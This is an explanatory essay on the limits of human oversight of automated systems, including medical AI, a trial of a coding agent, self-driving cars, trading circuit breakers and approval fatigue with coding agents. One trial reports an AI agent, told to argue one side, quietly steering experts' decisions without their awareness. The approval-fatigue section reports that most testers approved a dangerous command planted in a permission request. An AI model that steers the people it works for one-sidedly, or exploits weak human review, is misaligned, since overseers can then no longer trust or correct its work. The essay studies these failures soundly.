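An AI system that works well when a hospital buys it may fail later because the data change, an input is faulty, or someone attacks the system. People often assume that doctors will notice. Schlicker and colleagues tested this assumption with 30 doctors and 18 final-year medical students. Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with a visual display of the sound and help from an AI.

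The researchers told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, then made it deteriorate. It was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. In the last ten, they also paired each sound with a picture from a different recording, as an extra sign that something was badly wrong.

Half the participants saw the AI's recommendation before they heard the recording. The other half had to classify the recording first and rate their confidence, and could then revise their answer after seeing the recommendation. This is a form of *cognitive forcing*, making people think before they can rely on a machine. It should reduce anchoring on the AI's recommendation, since the person already has her own answer, and Schlicker and colleagues expected it to help.

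Accuracy fell from 81% in the first ten recordings to 58% in the last ten. The cognitive forcing group's first answers, given without help, did not get significantly worse, so harder recordings can't explain the drop. From the second block onwards, participants were more accurate than the failing AI but less accurate than the unaided answers. They rejected some of its bad advice but followed enough of it to do worse than they would have without help.

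Cognitive forcing did not improve accuracy overall. In the last block, people who had used it were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% of the time for those who saw the AI's answer first. With only 24 people in each group, this is weak evidence that cognitive forcing does harm, but it gives no sign that the technique protects patients. Other experiments have tested different versions of it.

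The failure is odd because the task had only two possible answers. When the AI was always wrong, everyone who had first classified a recording correctly then saw the AI give the opposite answer, and anyone who switched to it went from right to wrong. Anchoring cannot fully explain this, since these people had chosen an answer before they saw the advice.

Schlicker and colleagues suggest that participants doubted themselves more readily than they doubted the AI. In the cognitive forcing group, participants' confidence in their unaided answers fell sooner than their trust in the AI, even though those answers were as good as before. Someone who has read that a system is 96% accurate may well take repeated disagreement with it as a sign that her own judgement is poor. The researchers present this explanation as tentative because they found the pattern in an exploratory analysis.

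After the experiment, only six of the 48 participants reported that the AI had become less reliable, and 18 did when the researchers asked directly about changes in the system. Only the cognitive forcing group could count how often the AI disagreed with them, which was a useful clue to the change. Someone who is right eight times out of ten would expect to disagree with a 90% accurate AI on two or three recordings in ten, but with an AI that is always wrong, she would disagree on eight. Yet even when asked, only a third of this group reported reduced reliability, slightly fewer than in the other group.

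The formula for team accuracy, *a*(1 − *o*) + (1 − *a*)*c*, gives a rough idea of what the participants were doing. When the AI is never right, *a* is zero and the team's accuracy is simply the correction rate, *c*. So participants corrected about 58% of the AI's errors in the last block. If they had corrected the same share in the first block, the harmful override rate, *o*, would follow from

0.81 = 0.9(1 − *o*) + 0.1 × 0.58

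which gives about 16%. They would have been correcting errors at 3.6 times the rate at which they spoiled right answers, and with a machine that was right 90% of the time they needed nine times. This is only an illustration. The correction rate may have been different in the first block, when trust was higher, sound and picture matched, and there was just one wrong recommendation to correct. But the harmful override rate can't have been low. Even if nobody corrected that one error, participants must have spoiled more than 9% of the right answers to end up at 81%.

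Schlicker and colleagues propose two tests of whether human oversight succeeds. The person and the AI together should do better than the AI alone, or at least no worse than the person alone. In the first block, participants failed the first test, because the AI would have scored 90% without them. In the later blocks, they passed the first test but failed the second, because they would have done better without the AI.

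Neither test is enough by itself. When the machine is always wrong, a reviewer can pass the first test by getting only a few answers right. A hospital that relied on the second test could keep a reviewer who makes an excellent machine's results worse. A hospital would want to know how the reviewer and machine perform together, both when the machine works and when it fails, and how often the machine fails.

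In the experiment, keeping a person involved lowered accuracy by about 8.5 percentage points when the AI was 90% reliable and raised it by 58 points when the AI was always wrong. If a system were always in one of these two states, the person would improve average accuracy only if the system was broken for more than about 13% of cases. A fault that lasted one week in a year would affect about 2%. On accuracy alone, a hospital with a fault that short would do better to let the AI decide and concentrate on finding faults quickly. A hospital that might not discover a fault for months would have a much stronger reason to keep its doctors involved.

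Schlicker and colleagues think that hospitals and developers may be better placed than a busy doctor to find malfunctions, because they can monitor results across many patients and notice, for example, that a system has begun to report fewer murmurs. Sánchez gives a real case in which bedside use did not reveal the problem. When outside researchers checked a sepsis prediction model that was already in use, it scored 0.63 at telling patients with sepsis from those without, on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1.

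All this comes from a small laboratory experiment. Almost half the participants had no professional experience, though experience made no difference to the results. They had no patient to examine and no other clinical information, either of which might have helped them catch errors. Doctors at work are also tired, hurried and interrupted, which would make errors harder to catch. The AI's decline was unusually fast and extreme, and a real fault might be subtler, such as missing one kind of murmur. Because the blocks always came in the same order, the experiment can't separate the effect of a worse AI from that of a longer session. In the last block, the mismatched pictures may have caused some of the errors.

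### Advice on questions with no single right answer

Correction and harmful override rates make sense only when an answer is right or wrong. Much professional work consists of choices between reasonable alternatives, such as what to measure or which risks to give more weight. These choices are central to the case for AI that supports human judgement, since people who would happily let a machine do the calculations often want a person to make such choices. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that experts who give work to an AI agent, a system that carries out a task in many steps, still make the decisions that matter.

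Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested that assumption in a randomised trial, which Anthropic published in October 2026 as *Who's Aligned to Whom?*. Fifty analysts worked with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, on data about a fictional farming cooperative. The cooperative offered its members an advisory service, and its board wanted to know whether to extend it to every farm or close it. The board would extend the service if it raised productivity by about 3 to 4%.

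To estimate the effect, each analyst had to make four choices that had no single right answer:

| Choice | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Yield for each unit of operating cost |
| How to compare farms | Changes over time in farms that joined and farms that did not | Levels of productivity, adjusted for other differences |
| Which farms to cover | Those that joined the service | The whole membership |
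| How to weight them | Every farm equally | Farms that produce more count for more |

Each choice could move the estimate by several percentage points, enough to take it across the board's threshold. For each analyst and choice, the researchers tossed a virtual coin to decide which option the agent would favour. They instructed the agent to make the best honest case for that option, without falsifying data, and to change its position if the data clearly went against it. The analysts didn't know about the coin toss or the instructions.

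The analysts chose the option the agent favoured 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. For instance, an analyst deciding whether to measure yield per hectare or yield against cost would usually choose whichever measure the agent favoured. The researchers estimated that the agent's preference changed the probability of choosing an option by 72 percentage points on average. Assuming that nobody picked an option just to defy the agent, about seven in ten choices would have been different if the coin toss had given the agent the opposite preference.

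Prior opinions gave analysts limited protection against deferring to the agent. *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German article about the trial from KIberblick, reports that analysts who had already taken a side switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed, 53 percentage points more often than when it agreed. In 77% of the choices, however, the agent gave its view before the analyst had taken a side, and in 39% the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. This closely resembles the mechanism behind automation bias, in which early advice replaces the search for reasons against it.

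The researchers also assigned the agent a lean on the final recommendation, but this had a much weaker effect. It moved recommendations by 17 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). One likely reason is that the analysts already had an estimate to compare with the board's threshold, which left less room to persuade them.

But the agent had already influenced the estimate. In an unplanned analysis, the leans on the four earlier choices alone correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to extend or close the service, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. An organisation that lets an agent shape the intermediate steps and leaves the final decision to a person may therefore be giving that person less control over the outcome than it thinks.

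The analysts' own accounts would not have alerted the board. They remembered most of their choices accurately, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When the researchers asked them to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, some almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, infers that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence. The Transmitter also describes a much older experiment that found something similar without AI. The listing price of a house swayed estate agents as much as it swayed students, but the students admitted this while the estate agents mostly denied it and credited their professional judgement.

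The size of the effect is uncertain. The researchers instructed the agent to take a side, which an agent in ordinary use might do less consistently. The trial used one task with invented data. The analysts knew the statistical methods but were new to farming, and nearly a third had at most two years' experience of analysis. The researchers registered their plan only after 17 participants had started. Chance is still an implausible explanation for a gap between 86% and 50%, but experts working in their own field for an employer they know might resist the agent more.

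Experts might also resist AI advice less than one would hope. Research experience, self-rated skill, education and trust in AI did not reliably reduce the effect, according to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial.

The same report found serious flaws in method or code in 6% of the analyses done with the agent, compared with 55% of those done without it. The median time was also shorter with the agent, at 65 minutes instead of 90. However, 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！* (2026) explains that 11 of the 61 analysts recruited chose to work without the AI, and these people may have differed from the rest in skill or effort. The percentages correspond to about three flawed analyses out of 50 with the agent and six out of 11 without it. The gap is large enough to suggest that the agent prevented mistakes, but the comparison cannot establish how many.

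Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, report a less favourable result from a smaller study. Twenty professionals used the same AI agent on a data-science test that a large American company gives to job applicants. Those who delegated more completed more of the test, but were also more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and checked the agent's output, and finished less as a result. The two findings are compatible, because an agent can improve the average analysis even if the people who delegate most do worse than those who check its work. People who delegate a lot may also have been weaker analysts to begin with.

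### Whether being persuaded is a failure

The analysts in Anthropic's trial did not accept any wrong answers on the four choices, since both options were defensible, and the agent did not lie to them. Few people would say a doctor has failed when a colleague persuades her with sound reasons. Similarly, an analyst who knows little about farming might reasonably accept a sensible argument for measuring yield per hectare and get on with the work. On this view, the analysts were cooperating with the agent, and the trial's alarming name for their behaviour is unwarranted.

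Alex Imas of Google DeepMind took nearly the opposite view, calling the result a classic case of subconscious manipulation, according to 新智元. That seems too strong, because the analysts could read every argument the agent made and could have asked for the other side. In separate research on how AI assistants can disempower people, Anthropic distinguishes influence that informs from influence that distorts. The agent's arguments were honest, so they informed the analysts, but only about one side. The agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option, and KIberblick quotes the researchers as saying that it exerted its influence by "making the case for only one option". A lawyer also argues for one side in court, but the judge knows this and hears from an opponent, whereas the analysts had no opponent to listen to and didn't know that the agent was taking a side.

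The coin toss is the best evidence that something went wrong. If the analysts had weighed each pair of options and chosen the better one, the agent's lean would have made little difference, because a good case for one option does not remove the good case for the other. Instead, most choices depended on which case they happened to hear. An analyst could accept this if she was indifferent between the options, but it is harder to accept when the choice changes what the board will do and she presents it as her own considered judgement.

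That last problem concerns the board more than the analyst. A signature on a recommendation is normally evidence that a qualified person thought it through. If she largely repeated the agent's reasoning without saying so, the board believes it has two opinions when it has only one. Checking for errors will not reveal this, because each choice is defensible and the calculations may be perfect. Turner points out that an analysis can look sound while depending on choices its author barely considered.

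An AI model also differs from a persuasive colleague when thousands of people consult it. Colleagues disagree with each other, so their influence on different analysts partly cancels out. When the researchers ran the agent with no assigned lean, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. Ten teams that used it might reach the same conclusion and treat their agreement as confirmation, even though they had all received the same advice. The researchers warn about such false consensus, including in research on AI safety, where a person's judgement is supposed to be a check on the AI.

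The trial weakens a common argument for supporting design, that leaving decisions with a person ensures they reflect her judgement. To ensure this, a designer would have to make sure that she notices the choice and hears the case for each option before she makes it. The trial is not a good argument for compensating design either, because if the agent had worked alone, its preferences would have determined all of the choices instead of most of them. Nor does the trial show that AI is more persuasive than people, since it did not compare the agent with a human adviser who argued one side.

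### Rejecting good advice

People also make the opposite mistake and reject a machine's advice when they should follow it. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey (2015) called this *algorithm aversion*. In their experiments, people and a statistical model made forecasts, for example using business students' applications to predict how well they would do. Each participant first saw the model's results, a person's, both or neither, and then chose whether their pay would depend on the model's forecasts or a person's.

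Participants who had seen the model make forecasts were less likely to choose it, even when they had watched it do better than the human forecaster. They lost confidence in the model more quickly than in a person who made similar mistakes, and they earned less money as a result.

In *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found that people often gave more weight to the same advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from a person. Experienced professional forecasters, however, discounted the advice and were less accurate as a result.

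These results conflict less than they seem to, because the people in Dietvorst's experiments had seen the model fail, whereas Logg's participants mostly judged an algorithm they had not seen in action. This difference may also help explain why trust fell so slowly in the heart-sound experiment. Its participants read that the machine had an excellent record, then classified recordings without learning which answers were right, so they saw disagreements but no proven mistakes. If this explanation is correct, people will tend to trust a machine too much when its errors are hidden and too little when they are obvious, whatever its accuracy.

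In a randomised trial that Sánchez reviews, doctors worked through written cases that called for open-ended diagnostic reasoning. Those with access to GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023, scored 76%, and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 92%, so the doctors who had access to it could have gained up to 16 points by submitting its answers. They may have rejected good answers, or they may have asked questions that didn't draw out the model's best work, and we can't tell which from the scores alone. Either way, automation bias was not the main problem. Most of the judges who overrode the bail algorithm also made its decisions worse, so reluctance to use advice is not limited to doctors or to language models.

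The same person can reject good advice and accept bad advice on the same day. Participants in the heart-sound experiment rejected many correct recommendations in the first block and accepted many wrong ones in the last. In Dratsch's experiment, the inexperienced radiologists chose a wrong category for about 80% of scans when the suggestion was wrong and about 20% when it was right. They had trouble telling good advice from bad, rather than simply being too trusting or too suspicious.

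This matters because the obvious remedy for automation bias is to tell people to be more sceptical. The reviewer in the earlier example corrected 40% of a 90% accurate machine's errors and spoiled 5% of its right answers, which left 895 right answers in 1,000 cases. If a stern warning about automation bias leads her to override the machine more often, she might correct 60% of its errors but spoil 10% of its right answers. She would then remove 60 errors and add 90, and the total would fall to 870. Her trainers would still see a large improvement, because they measure how often she accepts wrong advice.

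An employer needs both the correction rate and the harmful override rate to tell useful scepticism from the harmful kind. Counting only how often reviewers disagree with the machine, or only the machine's errors that got through, is not enough. Measuring both rates requires mixing in cases with known answers or finding out later what happened. Choices without a right answer have no equivalent rates, but an employer could still vary which side the AI argues, as Herdağdelen and colleagues did, and see how often the staff's decisions change with it.

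## Decisions that are too fast for people

The doctors and analysts in those experiments had time to check the machine's advice, even if they didn't use it. Other decisions come too quickly for that. A person can prevent a harm only if

time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to act ≤ time before the harm

A decision has to come early enough for the action to take effect. Suppose a car is steering itself at 30 metres a second, and its driver needs three seconds to take over. The car covers 90 metres before she touches the brake, and it needs about another 50 to stop under hard braking. If something is blocking the road 100 metres ahead, she will hit it at nearly her original speed. A machine that brakes after a third of a second will stop the car in about 60 metres.

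An alarm mainly shortens the time an operator takes to notice a problem, and the operator may still have to work out what is wrong. If people are too slow, a designer can let the machine act alone, keep a person ready to take over anyway, or slow the whole process down.

### Machines that act only in an emergency

Bainbridge wanted a reliable automatic response to failures that unfold within a few seconds, and some fighter aircraft now have one. The automatic ground-collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) on the American F-16 compares the aircraft's position with a digital map of the terrain and, if the aircraft is about to hit the ground, steers it clear without waiting for the pilot. According to *Auto GCAS*, a page by the manufacturer Lockheed Martin, pilots can't always save themselves. They may be concentrating too hard on a target to notice the ground, or a hard manoeuvre can make them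 lose track of which way is up or pass out, in which case an alarm wouldn't help.

F-16 pilots often fly low or dive on purpose, so a system that activated early would get in their way. Air Combat Command, which is responsible for the US Air Force's fighters, therefore requires the system to activate only when necessary to prevent a collision, a rule known as nuisance avoidance. In an early save in 2014, the system pulled a pilot out of a steep strafing attack "at the very last possible second", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

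A conscious pilot can override the system, as Defence Blog notes, but it works without any action from the pilot, so it can also save one who is unconscious. It saved a trainee who had passed out from the force of a manoeuvre. Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* describes the trainee's later meeting with the engineers who had tested the system.

Lockheed Martin credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* lists 12 pilots and 11 aircraft saved since September 2014. The laboratory also estimates that 75% of F-16 deaths happen when a pilot flies into the ground, and that the system can prevent 98% of these. Both organisations helped create the system, and a list of saves doesn't show how often it acted when it shouldn't have. But the saves are fairly convincing, since an unconscious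 pilot in a dive has little chance of recovering.

The task suits a machine unusually well because nobody disputes the aim, the right action hardly varies, and the map and the aircraft's position supply most of the relevant facts. Automatic emergency braking in cars is similar. In a study with carmakers and the US road-safety regulator, MITRE found that it reduced rear-end crashes with injuries by nearly 60% in models from 2021–23. Other urgent decisions are much more complicated. An air-defence weapon, for example, may have only seconds to act, but it may also kill people.

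Auto GCAS compensates for a human limit, yet it takes almost no judgement away from the pilot, who still flies the rest of the mission. A shortage of time in an emergency is a reason to automate those few seconds, but automating the rest of the job would need a separate argument.

### A person as the fallback

In March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving unit killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber relied on an operator in the driver's seat to intervene in emergencies. The official investigation, NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the last six seconds. (NTSB is the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents in the United States.)

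| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | Driving normally at about 44 mph | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects the woman and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | Switches between "other", "vehicle" and "bicycle", and predicts no collision | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Detects an emergency, but holds back the brakes for one second and gives no alert | Looking down |
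| About 1.0 | Still holding back the brakes | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and starts a plan to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Turns the steering wheel |

Each time the software reclassified the woman, it discarded its record of where she had been, so it could not tell that she was crossing the road. Uber had also not designed the software to account for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk.

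The investigators calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to see the woman and start to respond, which would probably have been enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe. But the operator was streaming a video and had looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause and Uber's poor management of risk as a contributing cause, though whether she deserved most of the blame is a separate question.

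Earlier in the trip, she took control three seconds after the system warned her that it was disengaging. The alert before the crash gave her 0.2 seconds. Even if the software had sounded it as soon as it detected the emergency, she would have had only 1.2 seconds. The alert was therefore practically useless, and the fallback depended on her watching the road continuously while the car drove. The NTSB concluded that people are "very poor at this task".

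The car, a Volvo, already had emergency braking, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and the brakes could not prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated how its system would have responded to 20 variations of the woman's movements. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in the result and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. However, Thatcham Research, a British organisation, recreated the crash on a test track and also found that the standard car either avoided the dummy or slowed down significantly.

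Uber had delayed braking because it was worried about false alarms, which were also the reason for the F-16's nuisance-avoidance rule. But the F-16's system acts after waiting, whereas Uber's relied on a person who had no time to prevent the crash. Afterward, Uber phased out the delay, kept Volvo's emergency braking on, and let its own software brake to reduce the force of a crash that it couldn't prevent.

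### How long people take to take over

How quickly a driver can take over depends heavily on the circumstances. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues combined 129 studies in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (2019). Drivers took over sooner when the situation was urgent and when the car alerted them with a sound or vibration. They took longer if they were holding a device or doing something else that took their eyes off the road.

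Designers can't safely rely on average takeover times. Martens and Zhang (2020) warn in *Transition from automated to manual driving* that some drivers need much longer to take control, and that collisions are outliers in the distribution. Takeover times tend to vary more when the average is longer. Suppose they are normally distributed, with a mean of three seconds and a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds. If the car gives five seconds' warning, about one driver in 11 will be too late.

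A fast takeover may also be a bad one. Liang (2025) notes that drivers given more time generally take longer to take over but perform better, presumably because they use some of the time to understand the situation. To address this, *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025) uses a driving simulator to explore varying the warning with the traffic and with what the driver is doing. But a car can warn early only of hazards it detects early. And *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) points out that drivers of partially automated cars often intervene without a request from the car, so they have to notice the problem themselves.

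### Supervised and driverless cars

Partial automation steers a car and controls its speed while the driver supervises. If supervision worked well, cars with partial automation should crash less than similar cars without it. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, has found little evidence that they do. It studied Nissan and BMW cars and found clear benefits from emergency braking, but none that it could attribute to partial automation (IIHS, 2024).

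The Nissan result shows how easily crash rates can mislead. Rear-end crash rates were 49% lower in cars with a collision warning and emergency braking than in cars with neither, and 62% lower in cars that also had partial automation. But the extra benefit was just as large on slow roads, where drivers would seldom use the automation. Cars with partial automation were also more likely to have good headlights, and the differences were greatest in the dark. These cars are now old, and newer systems could be better. But in *The IIHS Tells Us Which Driver Aids Actually Work*, an IIHS researcher told Motor1 in 2026 that the institute still sees no benefit from this kind of technology and that people using it are more likely to be distracted.

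Tesla claims a large benefit for its supervised system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), and Waymo claims one for its driverless taxis. Both companies explain how they built their human baselines, and The Next Web reports Tesla's latest totals. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) provides an outside estimate, as does Fortune (2026), which examined Tesla's taxi service in Austin, Texas.

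| Cars | Who produced the figures | Result | Human baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, driverless | Waymo | 82% fewer crashes with injuries over 271.3 million miles, to June 2026 | Police-reported crashes in the same areas, excluding freeways, weighted by where Waymo drives and adjusted for unreported injuries |
| Waymo, driverless | IIHS | 68% fewer crashes serious enough to report to police, over about 50 million miles in 2021–24 | Human drivers in the same places and period |
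| Tesla, supervised | Tesla | One major collision per 5.3 million miles, compared with one per 660,000 | All US miles divided by the estimated number of vehicles in crashes after which a car needed towing |
| Tesla taxis in Austin | Fortune | 14 crashes in about 800,000 miles | One minor collision per 229,000 miles (Tesla) or one crash per 500,000 (a national estimate) |

Waymo's results are the strongest. Its cars had about three crashes with serious injuries or deaths, compared with about 58 expected from the baseline, though they have not driven far enough for a separate comparison of deaths. The baseline includes drunk and exhausted drivers and old cars, so the comparison doesn't show that Waymo is safer than a careful driver in a new car. A study by the insurer Swiss Re with Waymo partly addresses this by comparing Waymo's cars with recent car models. Waymo's cars still had 86% fewer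 claims for property damage and 90% fewer for injuries.

IIHS had to rely on mileage that Waymo supplied voluntarily, but it sorted the crash reports itself. It found 81% fewer crashes with injuries, very close to Waymo's figure. Results for all reportable crashes varied by city, from 76% fewer in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

Tesla's figures are much harder to interpret. In a letter published by Senator Markey's office (2026), two US senators object that Tesla counts its own crashes when an airbag inflates but compares them with a broader category of crashes. The average American car is also older than the average Tesla and has fewer safety features. And Tesla attributes a crash to FSD only if the system was on within the five seconds before it, whereas the regulator's reporting rule uses 30 seconds. If the software makes a dangerous mistake and the driver takes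 control six seconds before the crash, Tesla doesn't count the crash against FSD.

A fairer comparison is with Teslas that people drive themselves with the safety features on. These have a major collision about every 2.2 million miles, according to figures in Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* (2026). That reduces FSD's advantage from a factor of eight to about 2.4. Some of the remaining advantage could be due to when and where people switch FSD on. Koopman, in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, argues that uncertainty about the mix of roads alone could be larger than the claimed advantage. FSD's record may also be getting worse. Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, a newsletter critical of Tesla, reports that crashes have recently risen faster than miles driven. Tesla's figures measure the driver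 and the software together, so they can't show how safe the software would be alone.

Tesla's Austin taxis had too few crashes to show whether they were more dangerous than human drivers. Fortune put their crash rate at about four times the human rate on one baseline and eight times on the other, but the higher figure is doubtful. Companies report many scrapes that ordinary drivers wouldn't, and IIHS judged that only 22% of the driverless-car crashes it examined were serious enough to report to police. That share of Tesla's 14 crashes would be about three. The national estimate of one crash per 500,000 miles also seems to count crashes instead of cars, although a crash often involves two cars. National totals that Waymo cites imply that a car is in a police-reported crash about once every 300,000 miles, or 2.6 times in 800,000 miles. The 22% may be too low for Tesla, because the reporting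 rules became less strict in 2025.

The evidence for Waymo's cars therefore doesn't show that driverless cars in general are safe, but it does show that a car can be much safer than the average driver without relying on someone inside to take over within seconds. In some difficult situations, a Waymo car can still contact a remote worker for more information. That is a better use of human judgement than an emergency takeover, provided the car can wait safely for the answer.

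### Slowing the process down

If a process can wait, slowing it down gives people time to decide. Stock exchanges do this with circuit breakers, rules that halt trading when prices move too sharply. The flash crash of 6 May 2010, when American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes, showed the value of circuit breakers.

Regulators traced the crash to a trader who used an algorithm to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which track the S&P 500 share index. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the algorithm was set to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. If traders exchanged 100,000 contracts in one minute, its target for the next would be 9,000. If panic then doubled the volume, the target would double too. A person selling by hand might have stopped to ask why the price was collapsing.

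At 2:45:28 p.m., an automatic safeguard paused trading in the contracts for five seconds. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that selling pressure then eased, buyers returned and prices stabilised. The original algorithm kept selling until 2:51, while the market rose.

The regulators' report, reproduced in Misunderstood Finance (2010), argues that a pause gives traders time to reassess their strategies and lets algorithms reset. Five seconds is hardly enough for a person to understand a market crash, so this pause probably helped mainly by interrupting the programs' reactions to one another. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an advisory committee thought the pause had worked well but might be too short after major news. Regulators also introduced a trial rule that stopped trading in an individual share for five minutes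 if its price moved by 10% within five minutes. This gave people long enough to find out what had happened and decide what to do.

A circuit breaker combines the two approaches, since a machine stops the trading and people get time to think. It works because delaying a trade usually does little harm. Nobody can pause a car that is about to hit a pedestrian, but the car can travel more slowly beforehand. At 15 metres a second instead of 30, a driver who needs three seconds to take over can stop in under 60 metres instead of 140. Slowing each action helps less when the problem is the number of actions, as it can be with AI agents.

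### Whether the speed is necessary

A fighter pilot in a dive can't choose how long there is to react, but traders choose to trade in fractions of a second. Investors can put money into a company without shares changing hands that quickly. Even the deadline in Tempe was partly a choice, since Uber had set a 45 mph limit for its tests and could have set a lower one. When a company argues that people are too slow to make a decision, it may have created the problem by choosing the speed. If so, it could keep people in charge by slowing down.

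The usual reply is that anyone who slows down alone loses out to faster rivals. Suppose two trading firms each earn 10 if both wait for a person to approve their trades. If neither waits, they each earn 7, because they spend more on fast computers. If only one waits, it earns 2 and its rival earns 15. Each firm earns more by not waiting, whatever the other does, so both end up with 7 even though they would each earn 10 if both waited.

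This is a good defence of a single firm, but it doesn't justify the speed of the whole market. If anything, it supports a rule that slows every firm down at once. The 2010 committee urged high-frequency traders to show more responsibility, but that asks each firm to accept a cost its rivals can avoid. The trial circuit breaker was more practical because it stopped trading in a share across all US markets, so no firm could gain by continuing to trade it on another one.

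A rule that binds all sides needs someone who can enforce it. A financial regulator can halt a market, but no comparable authority can make two hostile armies wait for their commanders to think. If one side automates its attacks, the other may have to automate part of its defence, even if both would be safer with slower weapons.

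## Limits of attention and the supervision of AI agents

A supervisor can have plenty of time to react to a machine's error and still miss it. If the machine is nearly always right, the supervisor goes for long stretches with nothing to correct, and people are bad at staying alert when that happens. AI agents are even harder to supervise because they do far more than one person can comfortably watch.

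### Why watching is hard

In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why British radar operators missed signals late in their watch. He had people spend two hours watching a pointer that jumped forward once a second on a blank dial, and press a key whenever it jumped twice as far, which it did occasionally. His results, published in 1948, showed that they missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half-hour, about 26% in the second, and slightly more after that. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement, and it is the basis for Bainbridge's half-hour limit on an effective watch. People who alternated between watching and resting every half-hour did not decline.

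People also miss more targets when targets are rare, and rest helps less with this problem. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed this in 2005 with volunteers who searched cluttered pictures for tools, much as airport staff search X-rays of bags. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in 100 did. With rare targets, they gave up sooner because "nothing there" was nearly always the right answer.

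Human review improves a machine's results only if the reviewer corrects a large enough share of its errors relative to the share of correct outputs she wrongly overrides. The required ratio rises as the machine becomes more accurate. But its errors also become rarer, which is likely to reduce the share she corrects.

Even an alert supervisor may lose situation awareness, because monitoring does not require a person to keep track of what is going on as closely as making the decisions does. Endsley and Kiris tested this in 1995 with a navigation task in which an expert system gave people varying amounts of help and then failed. People who had left every decision to the system took the longest to make their own once it failed. They had noticed much the same facts as the others but understood them less well.

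### How much checking an agent needs

Suppose a coding agent takes 300 actions an hour, such as opening files and running commands, and its user needs 20 seconds to judge each one. Checking them all would take her 100 minutes for every hour the agent runs. To keep up, she would have to cut each check to 12 seconds and do nothing else. If she ran three agents at once, she would have four seconds per action.

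These numbers are invented but not extreme. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, in which each user instruction led to an average of about ten actions and sometimes more than 100. Checking 100 actions at 20 seconds each takes about 33 minutes. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it.

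People are quicker when the actions are simple. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people supervise a simulated assistant through a day of emails and travel. Those who approved every action spent 142 seconds on 18 actions, or about eight seconds each. At that rate, 300 actions would take about 40 minutes. But Yan described each action in plain language, and a computer command can take much longer to understand. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code that agents write.

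### Approval fatigue

Many agents ask permission before an action that might do harm. After enough requests, people stop paying close attention to what they approve, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. At the time of that post, users accepted 93% of Claude Code's requests. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

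A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. If 97% of requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer will approve 97% of them. Anthropic points out that the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, but a plan contains more to disagree with than a single command does.

Better evidence comes from an experiment that Anthropic commissioned with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

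Fatigue can't be the main explanation, although the decline looks like fatigue, because even the fresh testers approved the command about five times in six. Perhaps they had already learned that requests are nearly always harmless. They also had little to lose, since they were working in a test environment, not on their own projects. A developer protecting her own company's data might do better. Anthropic published the result to justify handing approvals to software, so it had an interest in a low figure, though a gap this large would remain even after a substantial correction.

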